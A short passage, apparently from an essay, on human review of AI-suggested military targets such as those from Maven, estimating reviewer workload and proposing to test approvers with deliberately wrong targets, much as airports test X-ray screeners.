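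An operator may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so useful human judgement has to come earlier, when someone decides where and when the weapon may fire automatically. For planned strikes, thorough checking is more practical than talk of seconds suggests. About 30 people working 40 hours a week could spend an hour on each of 13,000 targets in 11 weeks, and Maven alone has more than 50,000 users. Some targets would move away during that hour, but fixed targets such as buildings would still be there.

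The military could also test its approvers by occasionally giving them a target that it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard to prevent an actual strike. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. The results would show what share of errors the approvers catch, and whether that share falls when they have less time or when the AI has been right for weeks.
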